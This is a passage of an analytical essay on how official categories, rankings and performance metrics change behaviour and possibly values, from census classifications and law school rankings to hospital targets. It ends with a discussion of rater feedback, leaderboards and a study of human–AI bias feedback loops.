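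In the Philippines the same change took decades instead of centuries. In 1849 the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, ordered officials to hand out surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages, so in some places everyone's surname began with the same letter. Teachers had to forbid pupils to use any other surname, and officials had to reject documents without the new ones. Many local officials sent in incomplete returns or none, but by the twentieth century the great majority of Filipinos had a surname from the catalogue.

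In these histories, records changed first and behaviour followed, but it is harder to say whether anyone's values changed. Many people today would be sorry to see their family name die out, and their ancestors could not have felt this about a name that lasted one lifetime. Scott's closest example of such a change is ancient China, where the Qin state apparently imposed surnames on commoners and, on one account, created the patrilineal family among them. But historians dispute the dates, and the same policy gave fathers legal authority over their wives and children, which probably changed family life more than the names did.

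Land registers show more clearly that official records and people's behaviour can differ. In some Russian villages, each household farmed ten or fifteen scattered strips, which spread the risk of a bad harvest, and the village redistributed them as families grew or shrank. Villagers found this simple, but a tax official could not tell who owed what. The state wanted a cadastral map, which ties every plot to an owner, and early in the twentieth century it tried to replace the strips with separate farms. Some villagers registered the change but kept farming their strips. In British India, by contrast, officials recognised the people who paid the land tax as full owners, and millions of cultivators lost their customary rights whether or not they believed in private property.

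The Russian reformers hoped to change peasants' values. They expected a peasant with his own plot to want to get rich and to take up scientific farming. Scott reports no sign that peasants' values changed in this way.

Scott's clearest case of changed behaviour without changed values is the French tax on doors and windows. Officials counted openings because larger houses usually had more of them, so peasants built houses with as few as possible, and their health suffered for over a century. The tax illustrates Goodhart's law, but Scott doesn't suggest that it had the reflexive effect of making anyone prefer dark rooms.

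### What turns a simplification into a disaster

Scott thinks legibility is dangerous only in combination with other conditions. He argues that the great disasters of state planning, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers, required four things together. Officials had made society legible enough to reorganise. They held a high-modernist ideology, his term for the faith that experts could redesign all of life on scientific lines. They ran an authoritarian state willing to use force. War, revolution or colonial rule had left the population too weak to resist.

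The plans then failed because they left out what Scott calls *mētis*, a Greek word for practical knowledge gained from experience. A ship's captain can cross an ocean but hands over to a local pilot at the harbour, because the pilot knows its sandbars and currents. Workers exploit the gap between rules and practice when they "work to rule", doing only what the written instructions require, which soon brings production close to a halt.

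Judging whether a frightened friend needs comfort, a joke or a blunt instruction takes this sort of knowledge, and rating guidelines can describe only a little of it. Scott worries mainly that planners ignore or suppress such knowledge. People can lose a skill without losing the value it served; a retired harbour pilot, for example, may care about safe harbours as much as ever. Skill and value are harder to separate in kindness, because knowing what to look for is part of being kind.

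### When people adopt the category

Unlike a surname, which identifies one person, a category such as "Tajik" or "Hispanic" describes a kind of person, and people placed in it may come to see themselves that way. In *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect", in which classifying people changes them, so that the classification no longer fits and has to change too. His main example is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began diagnosing it around 1970, when patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists were drawing out more personalities as part of the treatment.

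Hacking leaves aside whether multiple personality disorder was real. He says that being a "multiple" was not a way to be a person in 1955 but had become one by 1985, meaning that people could understand themselves and deal with their families and employers as multiples. He analyses such cases by examining the classification, the people classified, the institutions involved, what everyone believes about those people, and the experts who supply those beliefs.

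Hacking mentions a rival view, that treatments change people and ideas do not. The difference matters for government categories because a state can treat someone as a Tajik whatever she thinks she is. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) applies his framework to the subject peoples of the Persian Empire and finds that it fits, but he sets ethnicity aside because imperial classification depends so heavily on "brute power". His account alone therefore cannot show whether people in a census came to see themselves through its categories or just had to live with them.

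#### Caste in the Indian census

British officials began counting Indians by caste in the 1870s. According to Badri's *Review of Nicholas Dirks' Castes of Mind*, by 1891 they had stopped basing the census on varna, the fourfold ranking found in Hindu texts, but the commissioner Herbert Risley brought it back in 1901. His officials ranked castes by social standing, and many groups petitioned for a higher place.

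The anthropologist Bernard Cohn's essay *The Census, Social Structure and Objectification in South Asia* (1987) started much of the modern debate. Cohn argued that the census encouraged Indians to stand back from their customs and treat them as something to describe, compare and defend. In *Castes of Mind*, Dirks (2001) goes further and argues that caste had been one of many local and overlapping identities until British rule turned it into the single system through which people understood Indian society.

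Petitions are the best evidence that the ranking mattered to people, but they don't show that it had not mattered before. Lee (2015) used them to measure how well castes were organised and found that petitions were most common among groups with middling literacy. He suggests that the poorest groups had no educated members to run a campaign, while the elites of the richest groups already had influence. This suggests the petitions were partly a political tool. A man could ask for a higher rank because he had come to see himself as a Kshatriya, or because it might help his sons get jobs.

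A better sign of changed identity is that people began to organise with others they had previously kept apart from. *Caste, state, and society* describes associations that joined sub-castes into much larger groups, sometimes across whole regions. It traces them to the census reports, but also to new means of communication and to policies that reserved places for particular groups. The census's share of the influence can't be measured from this history.

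Other writers think the effect is exaggerated. The Caravan's *Caste In Census* points out that caste is many centuries older than the census, so listing it does not invent it. The anthropologist Norbert Peabody showed that rulers in Rajasthan were counting households by caste in the seventeenth century. Fuller (2015), in *Anthropologists and Viceroys*, examined the policy papers of Risley and a colleague, Denzil Ibbetson, and found that their knowledge of caste had little influence on their decisions in high office. Fuller's finding is a good argument against the idea that the British ruled through their theory of caste, but a weaker one against Cohn, because a ranking that had little influence on policy could still humiliate the people near the bottom of it.

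#### Nationality in the Soviet Union

The Soviet state went much further in attaching consequences to its categories. In *Empire of Nations* (2005), the historian Francine Hirsch describes how ethnographers listed more than 170 nationalities for the 1926 census. In parts of Central Asia, people asked for their nationality gave their religion, clan or home town. Officials abolished some familiar categories, including "Sart", a common name for settled townspeople and farmers, most of whom they reclassified as Uzbeks.

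Hirsch also found that villagers used the new categories when the government drew borders between the Central Asian republics. Those who wanted land or water on the other side argued in petitions that they were really Uzbeks or Tajiks. She thinks these arguments helped make the categories real. Pretence could plausibly become belief this way, and the process resembles the experiments in which people defended an opinion they had never held. But we can't tell from the petitions whether the villagers believed their claims.

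From 1932 the Soviet state recorded nationality in internal passports, and within a few years it was basing the entry on the nationality of a person's parents instead of asking people what they considered themselves. In *Nationalism Reframed* (1996), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker stresses that the regime built nationality into both the republics and each citizen's documents. People's recorded nationality did not always match the republic they lived in, and some 25 million Russians lived outside Russia when the union collapsed. Nationality could affect university places and jobs, but Brubaker warns against assuming that everyone in a category felt part of a group. People can carry a label for decades and think little about it until a crisis makes it important.

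By 1991 many people cared deeply about nations that earlier generations would not have recognised. But the Soviet state had also given those nations schools, newspapers, official languages and governments, so the census category alone cannot explain that attachment.

#### "Hispanic" in the United States

Americans could choose whether to call themselves Hispanic, which makes this case closer to ordinary use of an AI system. In *Making Hispanics* (2014), the sociologist G. Cristina Mora explains that the Census Bureau had mostly counted Mexican Americans and Puerto Ricans as white. Activists objected that without separate figures they could not show that these groups faced poverty or discrimination. The bureau asked a sample of households about Spanish origin in 1970 and asked everyone in 1980.

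Mora argues that officials, activists and broadcasters established the category together, without needing to threaten anyone. The bureau wanted a better count, the activists wanted a national constituency, and Spanish-language broadcasters wanted a national audience to sell to advertisers. Each promoted the label to the others' followers, and they kept its definition vague enough for all of them to use.

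Hispanic adults in the United States have only partly adopted the label. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey, *When Labels Don't Fit*, 51% said they most often described themselves by their family's country of origin, and only 24% preferred "Hispanic" or "Latino". About seven in ten thought that Hispanics in the United States had many different cultures rather than a common one. After thirty years of official forms and television, the word was familiar, but most people still did not choose it first to describe themselves. Those who did use it may still have held the same values as their parents, since people can adopt a new name for themselves without changing what they value.

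### Does counting groups set them against each other?

In the largest statistical test, *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict* (2017), Lieberman and Singh collected more than a thousand census questionnaires from around the world. They found that countries whose censuses counted ethnic groups had more ethnic competition and violence, including civil war.

The causation could run the other way, because a government has more reason to count groups that are already fighting. Comparing past censuses with later conflict helps, since a war cannot cause a census that came before it. But tension often builds for years, and officials may add a question about ethnicity because they expect trouble. Lieberman and Singh also repeated the analysis with other measures of ethnic diversity, left out particular countries and regions, and checked for missing questionnaires. These checks help show whether a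 few countries or a country's ethnic make-up produced the result, but not whether the tension came before the census question.

Myanmar's 2014 census shows how conflict can both disrupt a census and be worsened by it. According to *Counting the Cost*, fear of violence had already led to the cancellation of a pilot in Rakhine State. A local boycott of the census later turned into attacks on aid agencies, and the report concludes that the count worsened ethnic and religious tensions. In a table of countries, Myanmar would appear as one census followed by more conflict, even though the hostility predated the census.

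How groups respond to a census also depends on what the results decide. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census* compares two places that share power between communities. It argues that groups are more likely to campaign over a census where the constitution assigns power to named groups, as in Bosnia and Herzegovina, than where power goes to whichever groups win votes, as in Northern Ireland. The two cases broadly support this, though other features of the power-sharing settlements played a part. People who campaign because seats are at stake may care no more about their identity than before, so conflict over a census is a poor measure of whether values have changed.

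### The case for being legible

Scott chose his cases because they were disasters, so his book can't show how often simplification goes wrong. To test his four conditions, someone would also have to look at ambitious schemes that succeeded and at weak societies where planners did no great harm. He drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American development project, but cut it for length.

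Scott also describes many benefits of standardisation and record-keeping. Officials cannot run a universal vaccination programme without knowing where people live, and standardised hospital reports let American health officials identify AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. A birth certificate lets its owner claim citizenship. Standard measures also protected the weak. French lords raised rents by demanding heaped bushels of grain instead of level ones, which could bring in 25 percent more, and commoners were demanding uniform measures before the Revolution. Local customs could also be harsh. In a hypothetical village that Scott bases on Southeast Asian practice, wives without children get no food during a severe famine and have to return to their parents.

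A state can use the same record to harm people or to help them. In 1941 the Amsterdam statistics office, under German occupation, produced a map with one dot for every ten Jews, which helped the Nazis deport 65,000 people. Scott observes that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed those people.

People also push back. French shopkeepers marked the old units on their new metre sticks. *Politics of Representation* (2021), a thesis on the caste census, describes how Dalits, the people whom caste Hindus treated as untouchable, used official statistics to press their claims as a minority. Hacking lists resistance as one of the forces that create kinds of people, and his best example is gay pride, in which people claimed a category that doctors had defined as an illness. Both groups did more than absorb what the authorities said about them, but they still organised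 around the authorities' category, so resistance can spread a classification as well as weaken it.

### From the state to the algorithm

The computing researcher Ali Alkhatib brought Scott's argument to machine learning in *To Live in their Utopia* (2021). He compares a trained model to one of Scott's official maps, which leave out whatever their makers did not need. A mapmaker with enough power can make other people live as if the map were complete. Alkhatib argues that this is why algorithmic systems cause absurd and harmful results, and that the remedy is to deny them power over people instead of only improving their data.

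One of Alkhatib's examples concerns models whose designers ignored transgender people. He writes that such a system demands that they "somehow shed an identity they can't". This describes being forced into the wrong category, but it counts against a reflexive effect in that case, because the person's sense of who she is survives the pressure. Alkhatib's argument about harm is theoretical, and he does not measure whether anyone's values changed.

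Later writers have taken the comparison in different directions. Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, doubts that companies are developing AI to improve the human condition and thinks commercial survival is the better explanation. Scott's planners, by contrast, meant well, though his book warns how little good intentions can help. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) focuses more on ordinary people, who it says are starting to see the world in terms of data themselves. That would be a reflexive effect, but the essay presents it as an interpretation rather than an empirical finding.

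#### Compulsion

Clavería could declare a document void, and Soviet officials could write a nationality in a passport. A chatbot company has no such power over its users, who can stop using the product. It has complete power over the language model, which it retrains until the outputs score well. The model therefore most resembles the replanted forest, and users are more like the villagers who lived beside it. Users may lose things that nobody measured, such as being teased out of a panic, but most can still get those from a friend.

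The forest case also suggests that any effects might be delayed. Today's adult raters formed their idea of kindness before they used a chatbot, much as the first spruces grew in soil built up by the earlier forest. If uniformly warm replies do narrow people's idea of kindness, the narrowing might appear mainly in raters who grew up with such replies. Only an analogy supports this, but it is a reason to be cautious about good results in the first few years.

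#### Public labels

Castes could petition because they knew where the census had placed them. A reward model gives users no rank or name to adopt, so it mostly can't give them a new identity, as official categories did for people who became Uzbeks or Hispanics. The exception is a profile that the user can read, which works more like the labels implied by advertising. But a system that has privately classed someone as fragile can still treat her differently, and she can't petition against a classification she doesn't know about.

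#### Benefits tied to a category

Seats, land, jobs and university places gave people reasons to claim a caste or nationality, and organisations reasons to promote one. Raters have a similar incentive when their next contract depends on agreeing with the company about what makes a good reply. Ordinary users gain almost nothing by being classed as people who like gentle feedback, and no association campaigns on their behalf, so their sense of who they are is probably under less pressure than it was for people in the census histories. That would change if employers or insurers began using these profiles to make decisions, because users would then need to know their category and would have good reason to conform to it.

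## Field studies of rankings and performance metrics

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990, and employers have used the rankings to judge the schools. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the best-known study of how people responded. It analyses their responses as reactivity, which means changing behaviour in response to being measured. A dean who moves money into scholarships because the magazine's formula rewards high test scores is reacting, whatever she thinks of test scores. The effect would be reflexive only if she came to believe that a higher-scoring class makes a better school.

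The sociologists Sauder and Espeland draw most of their evidence from interviews. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland 2007) reports on 140 long interviews with administrators, professors and staff, and 92 short ones with applicants at an admissions fair. *Engines of Anxiety* (Espeland and Sauder 2016) draws on more than 200 long interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn how people understood the ranking, but the two sociologists acknowledge that they are a poor way to work out how much of any change it caused.

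### One scale for every school

Espeland and Sauder describe two ways the ranking changed what it measured. One is commensuration, which turns different qualities into amounts of a single thing. Before the ranking, accreditation certified that a school was good enough, and each school could describe its own purpose. During the years they studied, the magazine based 40% of a school's score on its reputation, 25% on how selective it was, 20% on its graduates' employment and 15% on its resources. It then scaled the totals so that the top school had 100. If the top school had 22 points before scaling, a school with 10.4 would get 47.3.

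On such a scale, a school that trains lawyers for poor communities looks like a worse version of Harvard, because its graduates earn less and its students arrive with lower test scores. The scale also exaggerates small differences. In *Do Rankings Matter?*, Sauder and Lancaster (2006) reconstructed every school's score and found most of them bunched in the middle, where the magazine drew the lines between its tiers. About 68% of the schools in the top 50 changed places from one year to the next, often because of differences too small to mean anything.

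The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a ranking that starts out wrong becomes right because people act on it. Sauder and Lancaster estimated the size of one such feedback loop by comparing each school with itself in other years. Climbing one place within the top 50 brought a school about 19 more applications. It also raised the share of accepted applicants who enrolled by 0.18 percentage points, and the share of applicants with top test scores by 0.13 points. A one-point increase in the share of applicants with top test scores improved the school's later rank by half a place.

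Multiplying the last two numbers gives 0.065, so a school that climbed ten places by luck would later gain about two-thirds of a place from its better applicants. This effect is far too weak to produce by itself the vicious circle that deans described to the sociologists, in which a fall in rank drives away good students and causes another fall. Other feedback loops may add to it, since a university might give more money to a law school that is climbing. However, an earlier study that Sauder and Lancaster cite found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year.

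Law schools changed how they spent money and chose students. They printed glossy brochures for the professors and lawyers who voted on reputation, and one administrator put the cost of marketing at hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Because the formula used the median score, admitting a student just below the median did not help a school's ranking. Law professor Derek Muller complains in *Which law schools are most aggressively pursuing admissions UGPA and LSAT medians* (Excess of Democracy, 2023) that schools pass over stronger candidates for this reason. Careers offices spent more time tracking down graduates to record their jobs and less time advising them.

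Some schools gamed the rankings. One professor was shocked when his dean asked him to hand over the magazine's reputation survey blank so that administrators could fill it in strategically. Other schools moved low-scoring students into part-time programmes, whose scores did not count towards the rankings at the time.

### Deans who complied and applicants who believed

Most deans did these things while despising the ranking. One administrator said that looking for the school's name in the bottom tier was like switching on the light in an apartment with cockroaches. A new dean had argued as a professor that the school should ignore the ranking completely, but once in office he found that he had to think about it. His idea of a good law school apparently had not changed. Nguyen also treats the administrators as people who faced bad incentives, and reserves the term "value capture" for the applicants.

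The evidence on applicants is more mixed than he suggests. Sauder and Espeland asked the 92 people at the fair how much various sources influenced their choice of school, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranking came first, but its average of 3.22 was close to the middle of the scale. Other guidebooks averaged 3.01, friends 2.35, parents 2.18 and college advisers 1.57. Rankings seem much more dominant on the online bulletin board they followed, where applicants started 118 discussions about rankings in eight months and had a crude nickname for third-tier schools. However, people who post about rankings presumably care more about them than the average applicant does.

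Caring about rank can also be prudent. In a 2004 survey that Sauder and Espeland cite, 83.6% of law firm representatives said they consulted the ranking. An applicant who chooses a school ranked ten places higher over one that suits her may be thinking about her first job. Nguyen agrees. His example is a future immigration activist who wants the influence that comes with a well-known school but would trade some of it for better training in activism. On his account, she is captured only if getting into the highest-ranked school becomes her aim in itself.

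Students' shame about rankings is harder to explain as prudence. Administrators described students who felt that missing the first tier made each of them "a second-tier person and a second-tier lawyer". Espeland and Sauder also found that applicants saw rejection by a top school as a personal failure. Feeling this way doesn't help anyone get a job, so these students had probably accepted the ranking as a judgement of their worth. But many of the accounts come second-hand from administrators, and people felt bad about rejection long before 1990. The ranking may have changed what students were ashamed of more than how ashamed they were.

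### The boycott as a test

If law schools had only been complying with the U.S. News ranking, they should have changed course once the pressure eased. A rough test of this began on 16 November 2022, when Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop taking part. According to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*, six of the top 14 schools had withdrawn by 19 November. Yale objected, among other things, that the formula pushed schools to spend financial aid on high scorers instead of students in need.

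The magazine kept ranking the schools anyway, but it changed the formula. The Harvard Crimson reports that the magazine cut the weight of LSAT scores from 11.25% to 5%, and of undergraduate grades from 8.75% to 4%. It also dropped its measures of spending. Muller suggested that deans might regret this change, because they had used the ranking to get more money out of their universities.

Median test scores at top law schools hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. They stayed the same at Harvard, Chicago, Columbia and Stanford, fell by a point at Yale and rose by a point at Cornell, according to figures on TaxProf Blog. In December 2025, Muller was still asking whether schools would keep using a "2005-era model" of admissions (quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Legal education news of the week*, 2025). A month later, in TaxProf Blog's *Impact of Law School Applicant Surge* (2026), he called focusing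 on the median mostly a waste of a school's time under the new formula. He added that average scholarships had risen, though apparently no faster than inflation.

Schools may have had good reasons to keep their medians high without having come to believe in the median. Overall scores near the top are so close together that even a 5% component can change a school's place, as Muller pointed out in Excess of Democracy (2024). The number of applicants also rose by 55% in the two years to November 2025, so schools could keep their medians high without trying. The leaders of the boycott had less to change than most schools, because Yale and Harvard were already the only two law schools that gave aid based only on need, according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*.

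The habit of ranking law schools clearly outlasted the boycott. For the 2026 edition, 157 of the 198 accredited schools answered the U.S. News survey, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* (2026). In April 2026, Stuart Benjamin wrote on Reason that the new formula had ended the "T14", lawyers' long-standing name for the 14 schools that usually came top, and that a "T11" had replaced it. Applicants had one more reason to want a ranking, because large law firms had started hiring students before their first grades came out. A commentator quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke* (2025) thought the boycott had made the ranking less useful just when a reliable guide to prestige would have helped.

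In Kaplan's *Most Law School Admissions Officers Continue to Question the Rankings' Prestige*, 58% of admissions officers said that the ranking had lost some of its prestige, up from 51% in 2023. They still seem to think of schools as having ranks, so people can evidently keep that view after losing respect for a particular ranking.

### An index with no prize attached

Nobody pays a country for doing well in the Human Development Index, which the United Nations has published since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each converted to a number between 0 and 1, and currently takes their geometric mean:

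HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country that scores 0.9 for health, 0.6 for education and 0.7 for income gets an overall score of about 0.72. A country that scores 0.72 on all three gets about the same overall score, though its people live shorter lives and get more schooling.

Nguyen takes the case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016). As he retells it, the index came with a long report on the complexity of quality of life and a clear warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Most readers ignored the report, and governments became keen to raise their rank. This is good evidence that a metric can attract effort without money or threats behind it. Merry also studied the United States' reports on human trafficking, which grade other countries. The worst performers can lose some of their American aid, so a government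 that passes a trafficking law after a bad grade might only be trying to keep that aid.

Still, a high place in the index is politically useful, because a minister can boast about a rise and the opposition can campaign on a fall. A government's behaviour also does not reveal what its officials care about in private, so calling this value capture means treating a government's priorities as its values.

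The economist Amartya Sen, who helped design the Human Development Index, at first thought it too crude. His colleague Mahbub ul Haq persuaded him that only a single number could compete with national income for politicians' attention. If a government that had cared only about growth began to judge its progress by the index, its idea of development would be less simplified than before.

### Hospitals, schools and laboratories

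#### Waiting times in England

From 2001 to 2005, the British government gave English hospitals between zero and three stars a year, largely for meeting waiting-time targets. It published the ratings, and managers of hospitals with no stars could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood assess the system in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). In 2002, 23% of patients in emergency departments spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004, the official figure was about 5%.

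Some hospitals met the four-hour target for emergency departments by gaming it. They left patients in ambulances outside because the clock started only when a patient came in, or brought in extra staff for the week when officials measured waiting times. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but in a survey of patients the figure was 77%. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of them had "corrected" their times.

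Other hospitals shifted effort away from care that the targets did not measure. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and an estimated 25 people lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

Even so, the targets seem to have improved waiting times on balance. In a 2010 study of planned operations, the economist Carol Propper and colleagues found that waits fell further in England than in Scotland, which had no comparable system of penalties. They found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work or sent patients home in worse health. These results are averages, so they are compatible with what happened in Bristol.

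There is little evidence that hospital staff came to believe in the targets. Bevan and Hood describe "reactive gamers", managers who broadly share the government's aims but will cheat if they have a reason and an opportunity. Someone who leaves a patient in an ambulance to meet a waiting-time target knows that the patient is still waiting. In 2010 the government lowered the emergency target from 98% of patients within four hours to 95%, and performance fell below 98%. We would expect this if hospitals had been aiming at the number, but tighter budgets may also have contributed.

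#### Test scores and Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell predicted much of this in the 1970s. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law covers the damage to the measure. Campbell also worried about damage to the activity, and school testing was one of his examples.

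In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago test papers for suspicious runs of identical answers and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. In a 2005 study of Chicago schools, Jacob found that scores rose sharply on the test that carried penalties, with no comparable rise on a state test without penalties. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and shifted effort away from science and social studies.

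The sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings came closer to finding a change in values. *Below the Bubble* (2005) describes a Texas elementary school whose teachers sorted pupils into those sure to pass, those near the threshold (the "bubble kids") and those with little hope, and gave most of their extra help to the middle group. Some teachers were uneasy about this, but a high pass rate had become much of what made someone a good teacher there. This looks like application capture, but the study covered only one school, and a teacher whose colleagues all admire high pass rates may go along with them only to keep the peace.

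Testing can produce real gains in learning. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated in 2011 that the federal No Child Left Behind law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations by 2007. The scores came from a national test that carried no penalties for schools, so teaching to the state test cannot easily explain the increase. They found no such improvement in reading.

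#### Papers and citations

Scientists use publication counts and journal rankings to hire each other, even though setting many of their own standards should protect them from outside metrics.

Linda Butler reported in 2003 that when Australia tied university funding to the number of publications, academics published more, with the largest increase in lower-impact journals. This became a standard cautionary tale, but Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues reanalysed the case in 2017 and concluded that the impact of Australian research had improved. The evidence for gaming is better in Italy, which made citation counts important for promotion after 2010. Alberto Baccini and colleagues found in 2019 that Italian researchers then cited other Italians more, and that the increase was larger than in comparable countries.

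In *Thinking with Indicators* (2017), Ruth Müller and Sarah de Rijcke combine three interview-based projects on life scientists in Austria and the Netherlands. They found that metrics influenced how scientists planned projects, whom they worked with and when they considered a piece of research finished. Scientists considered a project worth starting if it would probably yield a good paper before a contract ran out, and finished when it contained enough for the right journal. They paid less attention to originality and usefulness to society, or redefined them in terms of the indicators.

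A metric that helps determine when an experiment is finished affects people's work more deeply than a target that managers try to evade. But a young biologist on a two-year contract needs papers, and could plan her work around the metric while regretting it. Researchers could compare her with a senior scientist who has a permanent job and nothing more to gain from publishing. If the senior scientist still chooses projects by where they are likely to be published, fear of unemployment doesn't explain the choice, although habit might.

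### A fine for late parents

The best-known experiment on whether an incentive's effects last after it is removed used money instead of a metric. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted the parents who came late. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for anyone more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose until it had roughly doubled. In the 17th week these centres dropped the fine without explanation, and lateness stayed at the higher level until the study ended. There was no such change at the four centres without a fine.

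On the popular interpretation, parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine turned her time into something they could buy, and the guilt did not return after the fine ended. If this is right, a few weeks of small fines had a lasting effect on how parents saw an obligation.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation that fits equally well. Parents had not known what a centre would do if they were often late, and may have feared something serious. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was a few dollars, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. If so, they had learned a fact, and their values had not changed. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it recorded when parents arrived, not what they thought they owed the teachers.

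The study of fines was also small. Parents at the same centre can see what the others do, so the fine had only six roughly independent trials. The last phase covered four weeks, too short to show that the change was permanent. A small fine can apparently weaken a sense of duty in some circumstances, but payments often do not have this effect elsewhere. In a 2013 review of field studies, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that 18 of 19 rewards for giving blood increased donations.

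### When the number serves the value

In the 1990s Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill their patients were. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Jonathan Kolstad, 2013) separated two reasons a surgeon might improve. He might lose patients because of the figures, or he might learn from them that he was doing worse than he had thought. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the second as to the first, which is almost the opposite of how people who game a metric respond.

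These surgeons cared about the number because they already cared about keeping patients alive, and death rates are a fairly direct measure of that. They used the metric as Nguyen thinks people should, to inform a value they already held. Even a metric like this can distort care, though. In other studies of surgeons' report cards, some doctors avoided the sickest patients, whose risk the statistical adjustment did not fully account for.

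Other people kept to their own standards despite the metric. One law school dean, whose university supported the school's mission, told each new class that the school was proud to be in the bottom quartile because it took chances on students and sent them into public service. The dean would have worried if the school had ever left the bottom tier. At Stafford Hospital, the emergency nurse Helene Donnelly could see that patients were not being looked after. She reported that senior colleagues were telling staff to falsify waiting times, and later gave evidence to a public inquiry.

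### The conditions, and whether AI feedback meets them

These cases suggest four things that might help a metric enter people's values: other people can see it, something depends on it, people encounter it repeatedly, and no other measure competes with it.

| Setting | Publicity | Stakes | Repetition | Rival measure | Sign of internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school applicants | High | Career prospects | Throughout one application season | None of equal standing | Some, mainly shame |
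| Business schools | High | Similar to law schools | Every year | Five or six major rankings | Weaker than in law |
| Human Development Index | High | Prestige only | Every year | National income | Governments pursue rank |
| English hospitals | High | Managers' jobs | Constant | Patients' visible condition | Little |
| Life scientists | High among peers | Jobs and grants | Constant | Colleagues' judgement | Some, in daily decisions |

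The stakes attached to a metric are a poor predictor of whether people come to believe in it. Hospital managers risked their jobs and mostly learned to produce the required numbers, while governments pursued the Human Development Index for little more than prestige. High stakes may even make people less likely to believe in a target, because those who feel forced to meet it can easily attribute their effort to the pressure.

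A rival measure seems to matter more. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 30 business school administrators, whose schools appear in several influential rankings that often disagree. Compared with law schools, a small fall in one ranking did less damage, outsiders were somewhat more sceptical, and administrators were much calmer about rankings. Direct experience can also serve as a rival measure. A nurse can see whether a patient is in pain, but someone who has never attended a law school has little experience to compare with a ranking. Newcomers are therefore probably more at risk than experienced people, as Nguyen's reference to values that are still forming suggests.

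Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, and researchers tend to study metrics that are already causing problems. The answers from this comparison are therefore tentative, and they differ for different people involved in AI feedback.

Raters encounter the standard far more often than any law school applicant does. Their records get little publicity, normally staying between them and the company. If a rater's contract depends on agreeing with the majority, she has the same reason to game the measure as the hospital manager, and can do it by guessing what others will choose. Developers should worry more that she never learns how the advice worked out, so the job gives her no evidence to weigh against the standard. A rater who has worked for years as a counsellor brings her own evidence, but a 20-year-old who has seldom advised anyone might take much of her standard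 from the guidelines.

Ordinary chatbot users meet almost none of the conditions because they never see the reward model's scores, whereas people who post on social media can see how many likes they get.

AI developers are the closest match to the law schools. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous replies, give customers and investors a ranking of models. Companies have responded much as deans did. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4, which let it choose what to publish. A company can game a ranking this way and still have a clear idea of what a good model would be. Its values would have changed if its engineers had come to think that a good reply is one that wins votes, but nobody seems to have interviewed engineers about this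 as Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans. Developers have several competing leaderboards and benchmarks, which should protect them as multiple rankings protect business schools, though the protection would be weaker if all the measures rewarded the same kind of reply.

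## Studies of people who use systems trained on feedback

Most people will encounter encoded values only in a finished product, such as a chatbot or a feed, without seeing the ratings behind it. No study has yet followed a moral value all the way from raters to users, but researchers have tested parts of that process, mostly by measuring what people perceive, believe or write.

### A slight bias that grew

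In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closest to testing a full loop. They trained an AI on slightly biased human judgements, then had other people use it.

Fifty people each saw a hundred arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each array were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers gave that answer for 65% of new arrays.

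Another fifty people then judged 300 arrays alongside the classifier. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. Before working with the AI, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they initially answered "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these initial answers before seeing the AI's response to the same array, so they weren't just copying it.

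Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the AI. This second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, and they were no more biased than the first group. Participants who saw the second group's answers did not become reliably more biased. Two further groups received false information about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
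|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Another person | No reliable change | No reliable change | 11% |

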